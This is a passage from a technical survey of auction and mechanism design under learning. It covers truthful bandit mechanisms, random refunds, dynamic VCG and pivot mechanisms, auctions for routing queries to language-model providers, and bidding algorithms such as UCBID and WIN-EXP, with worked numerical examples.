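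The last amount is negative, so the seller pays the agent. Equivalently, every agent pays her original bid for each click, and an agent whose bid was lowered also gets a refund of bᵢ × (her clicks)/ε. She gets this refund only with probability ε, so dividing by ε makes its average equal to the integral. The exponent 1/(1−ε) is a small correction, needed because lowering bids at random changes how many clicks each bid brings on average, and the payments have to match the new averages.

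Take the agent who bids $0.80 and would owe $42 under the exact formula. Let ε be 0.01, and suppose the other bids stay the same.

| What happens to her bid | Probability | Clicks | Her payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays at $0.80 | 99% | 100 | $80 |
| It drops, but not below $0.50 | 0.37% | 100 | −$7,920 |
| It drops to between $0.30 and $0.50 | 0.25% | 40 | −$3,168 |
| It drops below $0.30 | 0.38% | 0 | $0 |

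On average she pays $41.84 rather than $42, because the lowered bids slightly reduce her average number of clicks. She never pays more than her bid for a click, so a truthful agent can't lose money in any run. An earlier construction with similar regret could charge an agent up to (4n)^T times her bid.

The refunds solve the payment problem for any rule under which a higher bid never brings fewer clicks. The usual upper-confidence rule meets this condition only on average over the clicks. Suppose there are two rounds, and users would click either of two advertisements in round 2 but neither in round 1. The agent who wins round 1 then looks worse than her rival and loses round 2, so a lower bid would have brought her more clicks. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins therefore designed a new rule in which agents take turns. On each agent's turn, the mechanism shows her advertisement and updates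 her confidence bounds. It eliminates her once her upper bound falls below another agent's lower bound. After that, it uses her turns to show the remaining agents' advertisements, but doesn't update any bounds from the results.

This rule has a regret of order √(nT log T), close to the best possible for any bandit algorithm. Lowering bids at random adds at most εnT times the highest possible bid to the regret. With ε = 1/T, as Babaioff and colleagues suggest, this addition doesn't grow with T. The rule is deterministic, so the separation theorem would apply if the seller wanted deterministic payments. The obstacle in that theorem is therefore the missing information about payments, not difficulty in finding a good monotone rule.

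The drawback is that the payments vary enormously. With ε = 0.01, the payment in the example averages $42, with a standard deviation of about $513. With ε at one in a million, the suggested setting for a million rounds, the standard deviation is about $51,500. The agent would almost certainly pay $80, but there is a tiny chance that the seller would owe her $80 million. Setting ε = 1/√T would be less extreme. It adds a term of order n√T, so the regret still grows like √T up to logarithms, and the refund is about 1,000 times her bid per click instead of a million times.

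A seller who runs many separate auctions could absorb some of this risk. But a cleverer refund scheme can't remove it, because Christopher Wilkens and Balasubramanian Sivan later proved that the trade-off between lost welfare and variance is the best possible in the worst case.

The variance also weakens the incentive to bid honestly. An advertiser who ignores a one-in-a-million chance of a refund will treat the auction as one in which she pays her own bid, which gives her a reason to bid less than her value. The guarantee that honest bidding is optimal holds only for agents who care solely about their average payment.

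### Ignoring small differences

Padmanabhan, Bhat and colleagues (2017), in *A Dominant Strategy Truthful, Deterministic Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanism with Logarithmic Regret*, keep exact truthfulness and predictable payments but change the measure of loss. They object that the T^(2/3) bound comes from cases in which the gap between the agents shrinks as T grows. In a real market, there is no reason for the gap to depend on T, and if two agents are almost equally good, choosing the wrong one does little harm. They therefore let the seller pick a tolerance Δ and define Δ-regret as the welfare lost only in rounds where the chosen agent is worse than the best by at least Δ.

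Their mechanism, Δ-UCB, again has two phases. It gives every agent 8 × v_max² × log T / Δ² free rounds, where v_max is the highest possible value of a click. It then calculates an upper confidence bound for each click rate, multiplies it by the bid, and shows the agent with the highest product for the rest of the run, at a second-price charge per click. The expected Δ-regret is at most

8n × v_max³ × log T / Δ² + 1

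Δ-UCB stops learning after the first phase. This makes it truthful, but it also means that it isn't an upper-confidence algorithm in the usual sense, despite its name.

Although the bound grows only logarithmically in T, Δ-UCB still explores a lot when T is moderate. With ten agents, v_max = 1 and Δ = 0.1, about 110,000 of a million rounds would be free, more than twice as many as in the two-phase mechanism of Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins. Δ-UCB explores less than that mechanism only in runs of more than about 3.4 million rounds.

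The ignored losses become important in very long runs. Because the number of trials grows only like log T, Δ-UCB may permanently rank two agents in the wrong order if they are much closer than Δ. It then loses a little in every remaining round, so its ordinary welfare regret grows almost in proportion to T in the worst case. Δ-UCB therefore doesn't contradict the earlier result about clear winners, which applies to mechanisms whose worst-case regret grows more slowly than some power of T with an exponent below 1.

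Whether Δ-regret is a sensible measure depends on the seller. A seller who does not care about a difference of one cent per showing can set Δ to one cent and use a simple, truthful mechanism. But the number of free rounds needed for exploration grows as 1/Δ², so halving Δ quadruples it.

### Buying from producers who know their costs

The same information problem arises in the procurement auctions of Chen and colleagues, where a platform must learn how valuable each producer's service is under g different conditions. The platform buys from the producer with the highest estimated value minus reported cost, or from nobody if that difference is negative for everyone. It pays the chosen producer the highest cost she could have reported and still been chosen.

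Their exactly truthful mechanism explores for about (ng)^(1/3) × T^(2/3) rounds, ignoring the bids, then fixes its choices and payments. During exploration it pays producers the highest possible cost, so none of them loses money. Its welfare regret is of order (ng)^(1/3) × T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, if every producer gets enough trials under every condition.

Their other mechanism, which fixes only the payments, has a welfare regret of about √(ngT), but a wrong payment can give a producer a reason to lie. Suppose a producer's cost is 0.50 and accurate estimates would give her a payment of 0.52. If the mechanism has fixed her payment at 0.48, she loses 0.02 every time it chooses her, so she does better by reporting a cost high enough to avoid being chosen. Chen and colleagues show that such lies gain at most of order T^(−1/4) per round, provided that the best choice under each condition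 leads the next best by at least about T^(−3/8). Over a million rounds, the limit on the gain is about 0.03 and the required lead is about 0.006, ignoring constants and logarithms.

A grid search over possible bids in a simulated market estimated how much harm strategic bids might do. The search used information that real producers would not have, including how each run would turn out. With 50,000 rounds, the bids it found raised the average welfare loss from 370 to 805, though the second figure has a standard error of 324. With a million rounds, the loss rose only from 528 to 531. This suggests that manipulation matters mostly in short runs, but the evidence comes from a single set of costs and values.

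### Buying reliable AI inference

*Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) applies a similar auction to the market for large language models. A platform receives a user's queries one at a time and sends each to one of several providers. The user sets a minimum average quality, and the platform grades the answers to learn which providers meet it. Unlike the producers above, the providers start without knowing their average cost of serving this user's queries. They learn it by serving queries and can revise their bids after each one.

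In some rounds, the platform explores by picking a provider at random from those that have served few queries so far, and pays the highest possible cost, c_max. In all others, it considers the providers whose quality might still be high enough, and picks the one with the lowest value of

bid − c_max × (margin of error for its quality)

The payment is the highest bid with which this provider would still have won, up to c_max. It doesn't depend on the provider's own bid.

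Rontogiannis and colleagues prove that a provider gets the best worst-case utility by bidding its current cost estimate, if it doesn't know its rivals' costs and quality or how many queries are still to come. This is much weaker than truthfulness as defined earlier, because in the worst case the current query is the last one and the provider has no future to consider. A provider that expects more queries may do better by waiting. Suppose the payment for the current query only just covers the provider's cost. If it lets a rival serve the query, the rival's margin of error shrinks, and the provider can get a slightly higher payment for the next query. If it serves the query itself, its own margin shrinks, and the next payment falls below its cost. The gain from waiting is small once the margins are narrow, but the theorem doesn't limit how much a provider could gain in total from such tactics.

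If all providers bid their estimates, the platform sends all but a vanishing share of queries to the cheapest provider that meets the quality threshold. The average payment approaches the cost of the second-cheapest such provider. With the best exploration schedule, the average difference between the payment and that cost falls like T^(−1/3), up to logarithmic factors.

The simulations used recorded answers from small Llama and Qwen models, with 70,000 queries per run. In one setting, nine providers answered school mathematics problems, and in the other, four answered graduate-level science questions. By the end, the platform sent at least 96% of queries to the right provider. The platform needed about 11,000 queries to exclude one model whose accuracy was only 0.037 below the threshold.

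| | Science questions | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Payment compared with the winner's cost | 10% higher | 71% higher |
| Payment compared with the winner's listed price | 12% lower | 37% higher |

The auction thus saved the user money on science questions, where the runner-up was almost as cheap, but not on mathematics, where the runner-up was much more expensive. The comparison with listed prices is weaker evidence than the comparison with costs. Rontogiannis and colleagues had no data on real costs, so they assumed that every listed price was 25% above cost. Had they assumed 5%, the auction would have cost more than the listed price in both settings. The simulated providers always bid their estimates, so the experiment didn't test their incentives.

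### Low welfare regret and wrong prices

Several of these mechanisms have a welfare regret of order √T or log T. VCG regret also counts price errors, and a mechanism that rarely shows the runner-up's advertisement can't price the slot accurately. No mechanism can have a VCG regret below order T^(2/3) in the worst case, even with honest agents. The proof of this bound uses problems in which several agents receive something at once, so it doesn't strictly cover a single advertising slot, but the same trade-off between welfare and accurate prices applies.

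The next table compares how welfare losses and price errors grow in the worst case, ignoring logarithms and the number of agents.

| Mechanism | Welfare loss | Total price error |
|---|---|---|
| Two phases | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Random refunds, with ε = 1/T | √T | T, in almost every run |
| Δ-UCB | log T, if losses below Δ don't count | T |
| Procurement with fixed payments | √T | T^(3/4) |
| AI inference, with the best schedule | T^(2/3) queries to the wrong provider | T^(2/3) |

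With random refunds, prices are right on average, but in almost every run the winner pays her full bid and gets none of the profit she would have made under VCG. A rare, huge refund in another run doesn't offset this loss, because VCG regret counts the shortfalls in each run separately.

Δ-UCB sets its price from upper confidence bounds that stop improving after the free rounds. Suppose two agents both bid $1, their click rates are 0.6 and 0.3, and Δ is 0.1. Each upper bound is then about 0.05 too high, so the winner pays 0.35/0.65 = $0.54 per click instead of the VCG price of $0.50. She overpays by about $0.023 per round, or $23,000 in a million rounds, even though the mechanism shows the right advertisement in every round after the free ones.

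## Mechanisms for environments that change with each allocation

An allocation in one round often affects what things are worth in the next, but all the mechanisms so far assume it doesn't. Suppose a workshop can handle one job at a time. Fiona's job takes two days, starting today, and is worth 1.30 to her. Grace's job takes one day, has to happen today and is worth 0.60, while Helen's takes one day, has to happen tomorrow and is worth 0.50. The workshop should take Fiona's job. If it applied VCG to today alone, she would pay 0.60 for displacing Grace. But she also displaces Helen tomorrow, so the right price is 1.10.

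To charge such prices, the seller has to know how today's choice changes what is possible tomorrow. Economists have mostly assumed that he does.

### Prices when everyone shares a prior

*The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010) extends VCG to agents who receive private information over time. Each agent has a state, which is everything she currently knows about her present and future values, and only she can see it. The agents share a common prior, meaning they agree on the probabilities of each agent's initial state and of how it changes after each possible allocation. One agent's private information reveals nothing about another's.

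In each period, the agents report their states. The seller then works out the plan with the highest expected welfare, counting each period δ times as much as the one before, and carries out the first step. Let ω⋆ be the outcome he picks now and ω₋ᵢ the one he would pick if agent i didn't exist. As before, V₋ᵢ is the current welfare of everyone else. Let W₋ᵢ(ω) be the highest welfare the others could expect from the next period on, without agent i, if the outcome now is ω. Agent i pays

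pᵢ = V₋ᵢ(ω₋ᵢ) − V₋ᵢ(ω⋆) + δ × (W₋ᵢ(ω₋ᵢ) − W₋ᵢ(ω⋆))

The first two terms are the loss she causes the others now, and the remaining terms are the effect of today's outcome on them later. For Fiona, with δ = 1, the two parts are 0.60 and 0.50. The price is never negative, because ω₋ᵢ is by definition the best choice for the others.

A dynamic price can also be lower than the price in a one-off auction. Suppose a facility completes one task per period, three agents' tasks are worth 10, 6 and 4, and δ is 0.9. In a one-off auction, the first agent would pay 6. Under the dynamic mechanism, she only makes the other two wait one period, which lowers their total discounted value from 6 + 0.9 × 4 = 9.6 to 8.64, so she pays 0.96.

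With these prices, an agent's expected utility from any period on equals what her presence adds to expected welfare. She therefore wants the seller to choose the best plan, and she can help him do so by reporting her state truthfully. Honesty is best for her after any history and in any state of the other agents, provided the others report honestly from then on. An honest agent also never does better by leaving. Bergemann and Välimäki show that, if agents can have a wide enough range of preferences, no other efficient mechanism has these properties and also stops charging agents who can no longer affect any decision.

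This is slightly weaker than truthfulness as defined earlier, because an agent may gain by lying if the others' later lies depend on what happens today.

### A licence that can wait

The next example adapts one from Bergemann and Välimäki's survey *Dynamic Mechanism Design* (2017). A seller can grant a licence once, either this year or next, and the licence has value only in the year he grants it. Company 1 values it at 0.5 in either year. Company 2 is developing a product, and the licence is worth 1 to it if the product works and nothing otherwise. Company 2 will learn next year whether the product works, but it already knows privately whether the product looks promising. Everyone agrees that promising products work 40% of the time and unpromising ones never do. As before, δ is 0.9.

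Suppose company 2 reports that its product is promising. Granting the licence now yields at most 0.5, from company 1. Waiting yields

0.9 × (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.63

so the seller waits. Without company 2, company 1 would have had the licence this year, so the delay costs it 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05, which company 2 pays. Without company 1, company 2 would have taken the licence now for an expected 0.4, so company 1 pays 0.4 − 0.36 = 0.04.

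| | Company 1 pays | Company 2 pays |
|---|---|---|
| This year, while the seller waits | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Next year, if the product works | 0 | 0.50 |
| Next year, if it doesn't | 0 | 0 |

Company 2's expected utility is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.13, which equals the increase in welfare from its presence (0.63 − 0.5). If it reported that its product was unpromising, company 1 would get the licence immediately and company 2 would get nothing.

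The prior lets the seller calculate what the other agents would have gained without a given agent, so he doesn't have to experiment to set prices.

But the guarantees depend on the prior being right. Suppose promising products work only 5% of the time. An honest company 2 then pays 0.05 this year for a chance worth 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0225, and loses 0.0275 on average. If it knows the true rate, it will do better to call its product unpromising. That lie would raise welfare from 0.4725, if the seller waits, to 0.5, if company 1 gets the licence now. The seller has less reason to want the mistake corrected, because if company 2 is honest, his expected revenue is 0.1125 when the mechanism uses the wrong rate and 0.05 when it uses the right one.

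### Agents who learn by winning

Bergemann and Välimäki also apply their mechanism to a repeated auction for one item, in which bidders learn what the item is worth to them only by winning it. Each bidder starts with a known probability distribution over her own value, updates it whenever she wins, and reports her current beliefs to the seller.

The best plan gives the item to the bidder with the highest Gittins index. A bidder's index is the highest discounted average value per period that the seller could expect from giving her the item repeatedly, if he could stop at any time. The option to stop can raise the index well above her expected value. Suppose a bidder's value is 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0, and she learns which after one win. Her expected value is 0.4, but her index is 0.87 when δ is 0.9. The seller should therefore try her before a rival known to value the item at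 0.8.

The winner pays (1 − δ) times the welfare that the others could have achieved from now on without her, and losers pay nothing. Suppose δ = 0.9 and the uncertain bidder, whose value is 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, competes with two bidders whose values are known to be 0.9 and 0.5. The bidder with value 0.9 has the highest index and wins. Without her, the seller would try the uncertain bidder once and switch to the bidder with value 0.5 if the trial failed, for an average of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.67 per period. The winner therefore pays 0.67, more than either rival's expected value. Her price stays the same as long as she keeps winning, because nobody learns anything new about her rivals.

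This auction has an easier target than VCG-Learn, which solves its own problem only approximately and with regret of order T^(2/3). The auction bases the price on the rivals' expected values given current beliefs, so nobody has to find out whether the uncertain bidder would have valued the item at 1. VCG-Learn has no such beliefs to rely on, and its benchmark is the price based on the true values.

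### Balanced budgets

The dynamic pivot mechanism usually collects more money from the agents than it pays them. This is inconvenient when there is no seller to keep the surplus, for example when partners share the capacity of a joint project. Susan Athey and Ilya Segal designed a mechanism in which the agents' payments always add up to zero.

When the agents' values don't change, a known mechanism pays each agent the welfare the others can expect given her report, with another agent providing the money. This can fail when information arrives over time, because an agent may learn about the others before she reports, which makes the expectations behind the payments out of date. As Bergemann and Välimäki explain in their survey, Athey and Segal's mechanism instead pays each agent for the change her latest report makes to the others' expected welfare.

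In the licence example, before anyone knows whether the product works, company 1 can expect 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 next year. If company 2 reports that it works, company 1 gets nothing, so company 2 pays it 0.3. If company 2 reports failure, company 1 gets 0.5 and pays company 2 the 0.2 above what it expected. Reporting success instead of failure therefore costs company 2 an extra 0.5, as under the pivot mechanism. If company 2 is honest, the two payments cancel out on average, since 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6 × 0.2, so company 1 can't expect to gain from the transfers by manipulating them.

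The drawback is that some agents may prefer to stay out. Athey and Segal can rule this out only under extra conditions, including that agents are patient.

### Maximising revenue

In *An Optimal Dynamic Mechanism for Multi-Armed Bandit Processes*, Kakade, Lobel and Nazerzadeh (2018) look for the mechanism that earns the seller the most. In one of their examples, the seller has an advertising slot, and an advertiser knows from the start the value θ of a purchase to her. Both she and the seller learn how often users click, but only she sees how often a click leads to a purchase.

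The seller replaces each agent's value v with a "virtual value", which subtracts the profit he has to leave her in return for revealing θ:

virtual value = v − ((1 − F(θ)) / f(θ)) × (the rate at which v increases with θ)

F is the known probability that an agent's θ is below a given level, and f is its density. If θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and an advertisement leads to a purchase with probability q each time the seller shows it, the virtual value is (2θ − 1) × q. An advertiser with θ = 0.6 and q = 5% has a value of 0.03 but a virtual value of only 0.01. One with θ = 0.9 and q = 3% has a lower value, 0.027, but a higher virtual value, 0.024. If there were nothing left to learn, the seller would reduce welfare by showing the second advertisement instead of the first. He would never show an advertiser with θ below 0.5.

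When there is more to learn, the mechanism calculates Gittins indices from the virtual values and gives the slot to the agent with the highest index. Agents make an initial payment, and then the winner in each period pays a rescaled version of the dynamic pivot price.

The seller earns as much as he would if he could see every purchase. At the start, an agent knows no more than the seller about the results she will later observe privately, so he can charge her for their expected benefit in the initial payment. She profits only from knowing θ. Kakade and colleagues conclude that a search engine could charge per purchase without losing revenue, if it can commit to a long-term contract.

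Besides a shared prior, the result requires three conditions. The way purchase rates evolve must not depend on θ, the value must be a sum or product of a part that depends on θ and a part that depends on experience, and the distribution of θ must have a regular shape. The result would fail, for example, if advertisers with more valuable products learned about their customers differently from other advertisers.

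### Learning without a prior

A seller who doesn't know how the environment changes can learn that too. The usual model is a Markov decision process, a system that is always in one of a set of states. In each step, the seller takes an action and everyone receives a reward that depends on the state and the action. The system then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. In the workshop, the state includes the day and whether the shop is busy, and an action is the choice of a job.

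Lyu and colleagues study a version in which each round is an episode of H steps that always begins in the same state. They assume that only the seller takes actions and that he observes the state. If he knew everything, he would choose a policy and set prices by the VCG rule, with policies in place of outcomes.

Learning these prices is harder than in VCG-Learn, which can give every agent every allocation in turn. The workshop can't find out what Helen's job is worth unless it turned Fiona away the day before. In a longer episode, the seller may be able to reach some states only through a particular series of actions. As before, a standard learning algorithm would soon stop trying the policy that is best without Fiona.

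Lyu and colleagues therefore use reward-free exploration. For about the first T^(2/3) episodes, the algorithm chooses actions without using the agents' rewards. Instead, it assigns each combination of state and action an artificial reward that shrinks as it learns about that combination, and plans its actions to collect as much of this reward as possible. This leads it to explore less familiar parts of the system. It charges nothing in this phase but records the rewards that the agents report. By the end, it has enough data to estimate the value of any policy for any group of agents, including policies it has never tried.

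In each later episode, the algorithm does three things:

1. It plans with all the agents' rewards to find a policy, and runs that policy.
2. For each agent, it plans again without her rewards, to estimate the best the others could have had.
3. It estimates what the others get under the policy it runs, and charges her the difference.

As in VCG-Learn, the seller can calculate these estimates from upper or lower confidence bounds to choose which side benefits from the errors.

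To handle systems with a huge number of states, the algorithm assumes that rewards and transition probabilities depend linearly on d known features. If it uses only the data from the exploration phase, its welfare regret is then, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

(nH + d^(3/2) × H³) × T^(2/3)

The published theorem gives the exponent of d as 2/3, but the proof gives 3/2. If the algorithm keeps using new data, the H³ term grows only as √T, and the exploration term, nH × T^(2/3), remains.

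Lyu and colleagues also prove a lower bound on VCG regret of order n^(4/3) × H^(2/3) × T^(2/3), plus a term that grows like √T. So the changing environment doesn't worsen the dependence on T, though the upper and lower bounds still differ widely in the other factors. With ten agents, ten steps and ten features, the part of the upper bound with H³ falls below the agents' highest possible total reward, nHT, only after about 32 million episodes, even ignoring constants and logarithms, so the bound is of little use for shorter runs. The seller also has to know T in advance to decide how long to explore.

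The mechanism is asymptotically individually rational, and an agent's total gain from lying is at most of order T^(2/3). But the theorem covers only lies in which an agent replaces her true reward function with a false one and sticks to it. Reward-free exploration does prevent agents from using their reports to manipulate which parts of the system the seller explores.

A seller with good records may not need to explore. *Pessimism meets VCG* learns dynamic VCG prices from past data alone, and the mechanism is approximately efficient, truthful and individually rational if the data cover the relevant policies well enough. This is a significant condition, because a seller who has always acted sensibly will have few records of what would happen without an important agent. If the workshop has always taken Fiona's jobs, its records can't show what Helen would have gained.

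### Environments that never reset

In many markets, a seller who allocates badly cannot reset and has to continue from the situation that allocation created. Leon and Etesami study this case over an unlimited number of rounds, where everyone cares about average utility.

Without resets, a change of policy takes time to show its full effect, because the market first has to settle into its new pattern. An agent's lies can also do more harm, since they may lead the seller into bad states that take many rounds to leave.

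Leon and Etesami divide time into blocks of increasing length, and the seller keeps the same policy and prices throughout a block. Each block starts with a short period in which the seller charges nothing while the market settles. He then charges his prices and collects reports. At the end of the block, he updates his estimates and solves n + 1 optimisation problems, one with all n agents and one leaving out each agent in turn. He considers only policies that use every action in every state for at least a share q of all rounds. He therefore keeps learning about every action in every state while running a nearly optimal policy, and needs no separate exploration phase.

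The forced variety costs up to about ε per round for each agent, where ε is a tolerance that the seller chooses and that determines how large q can be. Ignoring logarithms and factors that describe the market, the welfare regret is at most of order

n × ε × T + n × q^(−1/3) × T^(2/3)

The bounds on the seller's and the bidders' regret are n times as large. With a fixed ε, the loss per round never falls to zero. Leon and Etesami say that a seller who knows T can get regret of order T^(2/3) by setting ε to about T^(−1/3). This overlooks the link between ε and q. If some action is worse than the best one by a fixed amount, using it for a share q of the time loses an amount proportional to q, so q can't be larger than order ε. With ε at T^(−1/3), the bound is then of order T^(7/9). The bound is smallest when ε is T^(−1/4), which gives T^(3/4). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is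 about 32,000 instead of 10,000. A better proof or algorithm might achieve the T^(2/3) rate, but the published bound doesn't establish it for markets where some action is worse by a fixed amount.

The model also assumes that, whatever the seller does, the market has at least a fixed probability α of moving from any state to any other in a single round. The workshop violates this assumption because it is certain to be busy on the second day of Fiona's job. Any market in which stocks run down gradually or a contract lasts several rounds violates it too.

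In the algorithm's first block, the seller allocates at random and, once the settling period is over, charges every bidder 1 per round, which is the highest possible reward. With five states, four actions, α = 0.1, q = 0.01 and a 5% error tolerance, this lasts about 24,000 rounds. The losses don't affect an average over unlimited time, but in practice they would give bidders good reason to leave. A seller could presumably make the first block free, as VCG-Learn does with its trials.

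The truthfulness guarantee covers any lying strategy a bidder might use, but it assumes that all the other bidders report from fixed distributions. The theorem for VCG-Learn under OPT makes the same assumption, except that here the distributions may also depend on the current state. Individual rationality holds in the long run whatever the other bidders do.

### Charging AI agents for the harm they cause

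*The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) proposes using VCG payments to make AI agents bear the costs they impose on others. It compares an AI system that pursues a narrow goal to a factory that pollutes because it doesn't pay for the damage. In the proposed scheme, each AI agent states at every step how much it values each possible combination of everyone's actions. A central mechanism then picks the actions and sets the payments by the VCG rule. In one example, a factory can make one unit in each of two steps. Two agents that value a unit at 100 and 80 are present from the start, and a third that values it at 60 arrives for the second step. The first two get the units and each pays 60, because the third would have got a unit if either of them had been absent.

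An agent does best by reporting its valuation honestly if the others do the same, but Ng and colleagues acknowledge that this result depends on "extreme assumptions". Every agent must know exactly how the environment works, and its valuation must include its future rewards and payments, which depend on what the others will do. The simpler valuations they examine either fail to maximise welfare consistently or give agents a reason to lie. They also survey ways to learn the valuations from experience, including the VCG learning methods above, but the proof that honesty is best doesn't apply to agents that are still learning. The scheme also needs a central mechanism that controls every action, and it charges only for harm to agents that submit valuations, so an AI system would pay nothing for harming people outside the scheme.

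## Bidders who learn their own values

Many sellers repeatedly run an auction with fixed rules and never ask buyers how a purchase turned out. A bidder who doesn't know what the item is worth to her has to find out by winning it, at whatever price the auction sets, so she must decide how to bid while she learns.

### Bidding above the estimate

*Online learning in repeated auctions* (Weed, Perchet and Rigollet, 2015) studies this problem for the second-price auction, the one-item case of VCG. In each of T rounds, a bidder submits a bid between 0 and 1. If she wins, she pays the highest competing bid and receives a reward whose average is her value v. If she loses, she learns nothing about v. If she knew v, she would bid it every round, so her regret is how much less she gains than she would have by always bidding v against the same competing bids.

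Bidding the average of her past rewards is a poor strategy, because only some errors correct themselves. If the average is too high, she wins, and new rewards bring it down. If it is too low, she may never win again, and the error stays. Weed and colleagues' strategy, UCBID, therefore adds a margin. After w wins, the bid in round t is

average reward so far + √(3 log t / (2w)), or 1 if that is smaller

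With this margin, the chance that she bids below v in round t is at most 1/t², so underbidding costs her less than 2 over the whole run.

Overbidding is cheaper than it looks because her own bid doesn't set the price. If v is 0.6 and she bids 0.7, she loses money only if the highest competing bid is between 0.6 and 0.7, and then at most 0.1. Each such loss also gives her another reward to learn from. After w wins, her bid is above v by at most about √(6 log T / w), and the sum of these amounts over T wins is at most 2√(6T log T). If no competing bid ever falls within Δ above v, the losses stop after about 6 log T / Δ² wins. Together,

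regret ≤ 3 + the smaller of 12 log T / Δ and 2√(6T log T)

Over a million rounds, this is about 18,200 whatever the competitors do, and about 1,660 if Δ is 0.1. The competitors may choose their bids to harm her, as long as those bids don't depend on the reward she is about to get.

Real competing bids rarely leave a gap above v. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of a harmful bid and the loss from it are both of order √(log T / w) after w wins. The expected loss is of order log T / w, which adds up to order log² T. Regret is larger when competing bids cluster just above v. In a hard case, a competitor always bids 0.501 and v is either 0.500 or 0.502. It takes hundreds of thousands of wins to tell the two values apart, and no strategy can keep the loss below order √T for both.

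That is still better than VCG-Learn's T^(2/3) because, as in ordinary bandit problems, the loss from each trial is no larger than the error the trial helps to correct.

Weed and colleagues also drop the assumption that rewards have a fixed average. The best fixed bid may then be far from the average value. Suppose half of the items are worth 1 and attract a competing bid of 0.6, while the other half are worth nothing and attract a bid of 0.3. The average value is 0.5, but a bid of 0.5 wins only the worthless items and loses an average of 0.15 per round, while a bid of 0.7 wins every item and earns an average of 0.05.

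For such cases, they propose a strategy that bids at random, favouring ranges of bids that have done well. Every competing bid it observes splits one range into two, so the strategy must see the competing bid even after a loss. If the best fixed bid lies in a gap of width d between neighbouring competing bids, the expected regret is at most 4√(T log(1/d)). The dependence on d is unavoidable, because an opponent can keep moving the best bid into a narrower gap.

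### One round, every bid

After an auction, advertisers often know more than whether they won. Google and Microsoft have offered bid simulators, which show how many clicks an advertiser would have received at other bids and what those clicks would have cost. *Learning to Bid Without Knowing your Value* (Feng, Podimata and Syrgkanis, 2018) presents WIN-EXP, a bidding algorithm designed to use this information.

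An ordinary bandit algorithm treats each possible bid as a separate option and learns only about the one it tried. But an advertiser's expected utility from a bid b is x(b) × (v − p(b)), where x(b) is the probability of a click and p(b) the price per click. If she sees both curves and gets a click, which reveals v, she can calculate the utility of every bid she might have made. WIN-EXP works like this:

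1. The bidder draws a bid at random from her current probabilities, which are equal at first.
2. After the auction, she sees the curves x and p for that round. She sees v only if she gets a click.
3. She calculates a score for every possible bid b. If she got a click, the score is (v − p(b) − 1) × x(b)/X. Otherwise it is −(1 − x(b))/(1 − X). Here X is the chance of a click before she drew her bid.
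4. She multiplies each bid's probability by exp(η × score) and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The step size η is √(2 log B / (5T)) for B possible bids.

Dividing by X or 1 − X corrects for the bidder seeing v only some of the time. For example, suppose she bids 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 with equal probability in a second-price auction. The item is worth 0.7 to her and the competing bid is 0.4. Two of her three possible bids would win, so X is 2/3.

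| Bid | Score if she wins | Score if she loses | Average score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −1.05 | 0 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | −1.05 | 0 | −0.7 | 0.3 |

After a win, the update oddly favours the losing bid of 0.2, but the penalty after a loss outweighs this. On average, each bid's score is exactly 1 below its true utility. Subtracting 1 from every bid's utility preserves the ranking and keeps the scores from being positive, which the proof requires.

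WIN-EXP's regret over T rounds with B possible bids is at most 4√(T log B), even if values and competing bids change arbitrarily. Ordinary bandit algorithms have regret of order √(TB) because their scores are noisier. Their expected squared score, weighted by each bid's current probability, grows with B, while under WIN-EXP it is at most 5 for any number of bids. Over a million rounds, going from 100 possible bids to 10,000 raises the WIN-EXP bound from about 8,600 to 12,100 and the ordinary rate, ignoring constants, from 10,000 to 100,000.

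WIN-EXP also works in first-price auctions, where the winner pays her own bid, because it doesn't rely on honest bidding being optimal. If an auction can give the bidder any one of k different items, each with its own unknown value, the bound becomes 2√(2(k + 1)T log B).

Feng and colleagues tested WIN-EXP in a simulated search auction with 20 bidders, 3 advertising slots and bids in steps of 0.01, running each setting 30 times. In some settings the other bidders all bid at random, and in others four of them were also learning. WIN-EXP had lower average regret than EXP3, a standard bandit algorithm, against every type of opponent. Finer steps between bids hurt EXP3 but not WIN-EXP.

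They also added noise to the click rates behind the curves, with a variance of 1/100, 1/1,000 or 1/10,000. WIN-EXP still did better than EXP3 on average, though its lead was less clear with the most noise. In another test, the bidder saw only the click rate and price for her own bid and estimated the curves by regression, which worked nearly as well as seeing them. These results are good evidence that the curves are worth using, but they don't show that WIN-EXP is the best way to use them, because EXP3 ignores them.

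### Values that fall after a win

In the settings covered so far, winning one auction doesn't affect what the next item is worth. In advertising it often does, since someone who has just seen an advertisement is less likely to respond if shown it again a minute later. Bidding one's value is then a mistake, even in a second-price auction.

Suppose an advertisement is worth 0.8 the first time a user sees it and 0.2 the second time. Two auctions for this user come up, with competing bids of 0.7 and then 0.3. An advertiser who always bids her current value wins the first, gains 0.1, and loses the second. If she had let the first one go, she would have won the second and gained 0.5. Her best bid in the first auction is

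current value − (future utility if she loses − future utility if she wins)

which is 0.8 − (0.5 − 0) = 0.3.

Heymann, Gilotte and Chan-Renous (2023), in *Repeated Bidding with Dynamic Value*, worked out the best bids when a bidder's value drops after each win and then gradually recovers. In one simulation with ten auctions per unit of time, the best strategy earned 0.52 per unit of time and truthful bidding earned 0.38. With one auction every ten units, the two earned nearly the same, 0.045 and 0.043, because the value had usually recovered by the next auction. In the cases tested, bidding the right constant fraction of the current value earned more than 99% of the best possible amount.

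These calculations assume that the bidder knows how her value recovers and how high others bid. *Learning to Bid in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Dynamic Values* (Heymann and Sakhi, 2026) lets her learn both over N episodes, each a series of auctions for one user. After each episode she sees only the total value of her wins, but she knows when she won, so she can still estimate the recovery curve by regression across episodes.

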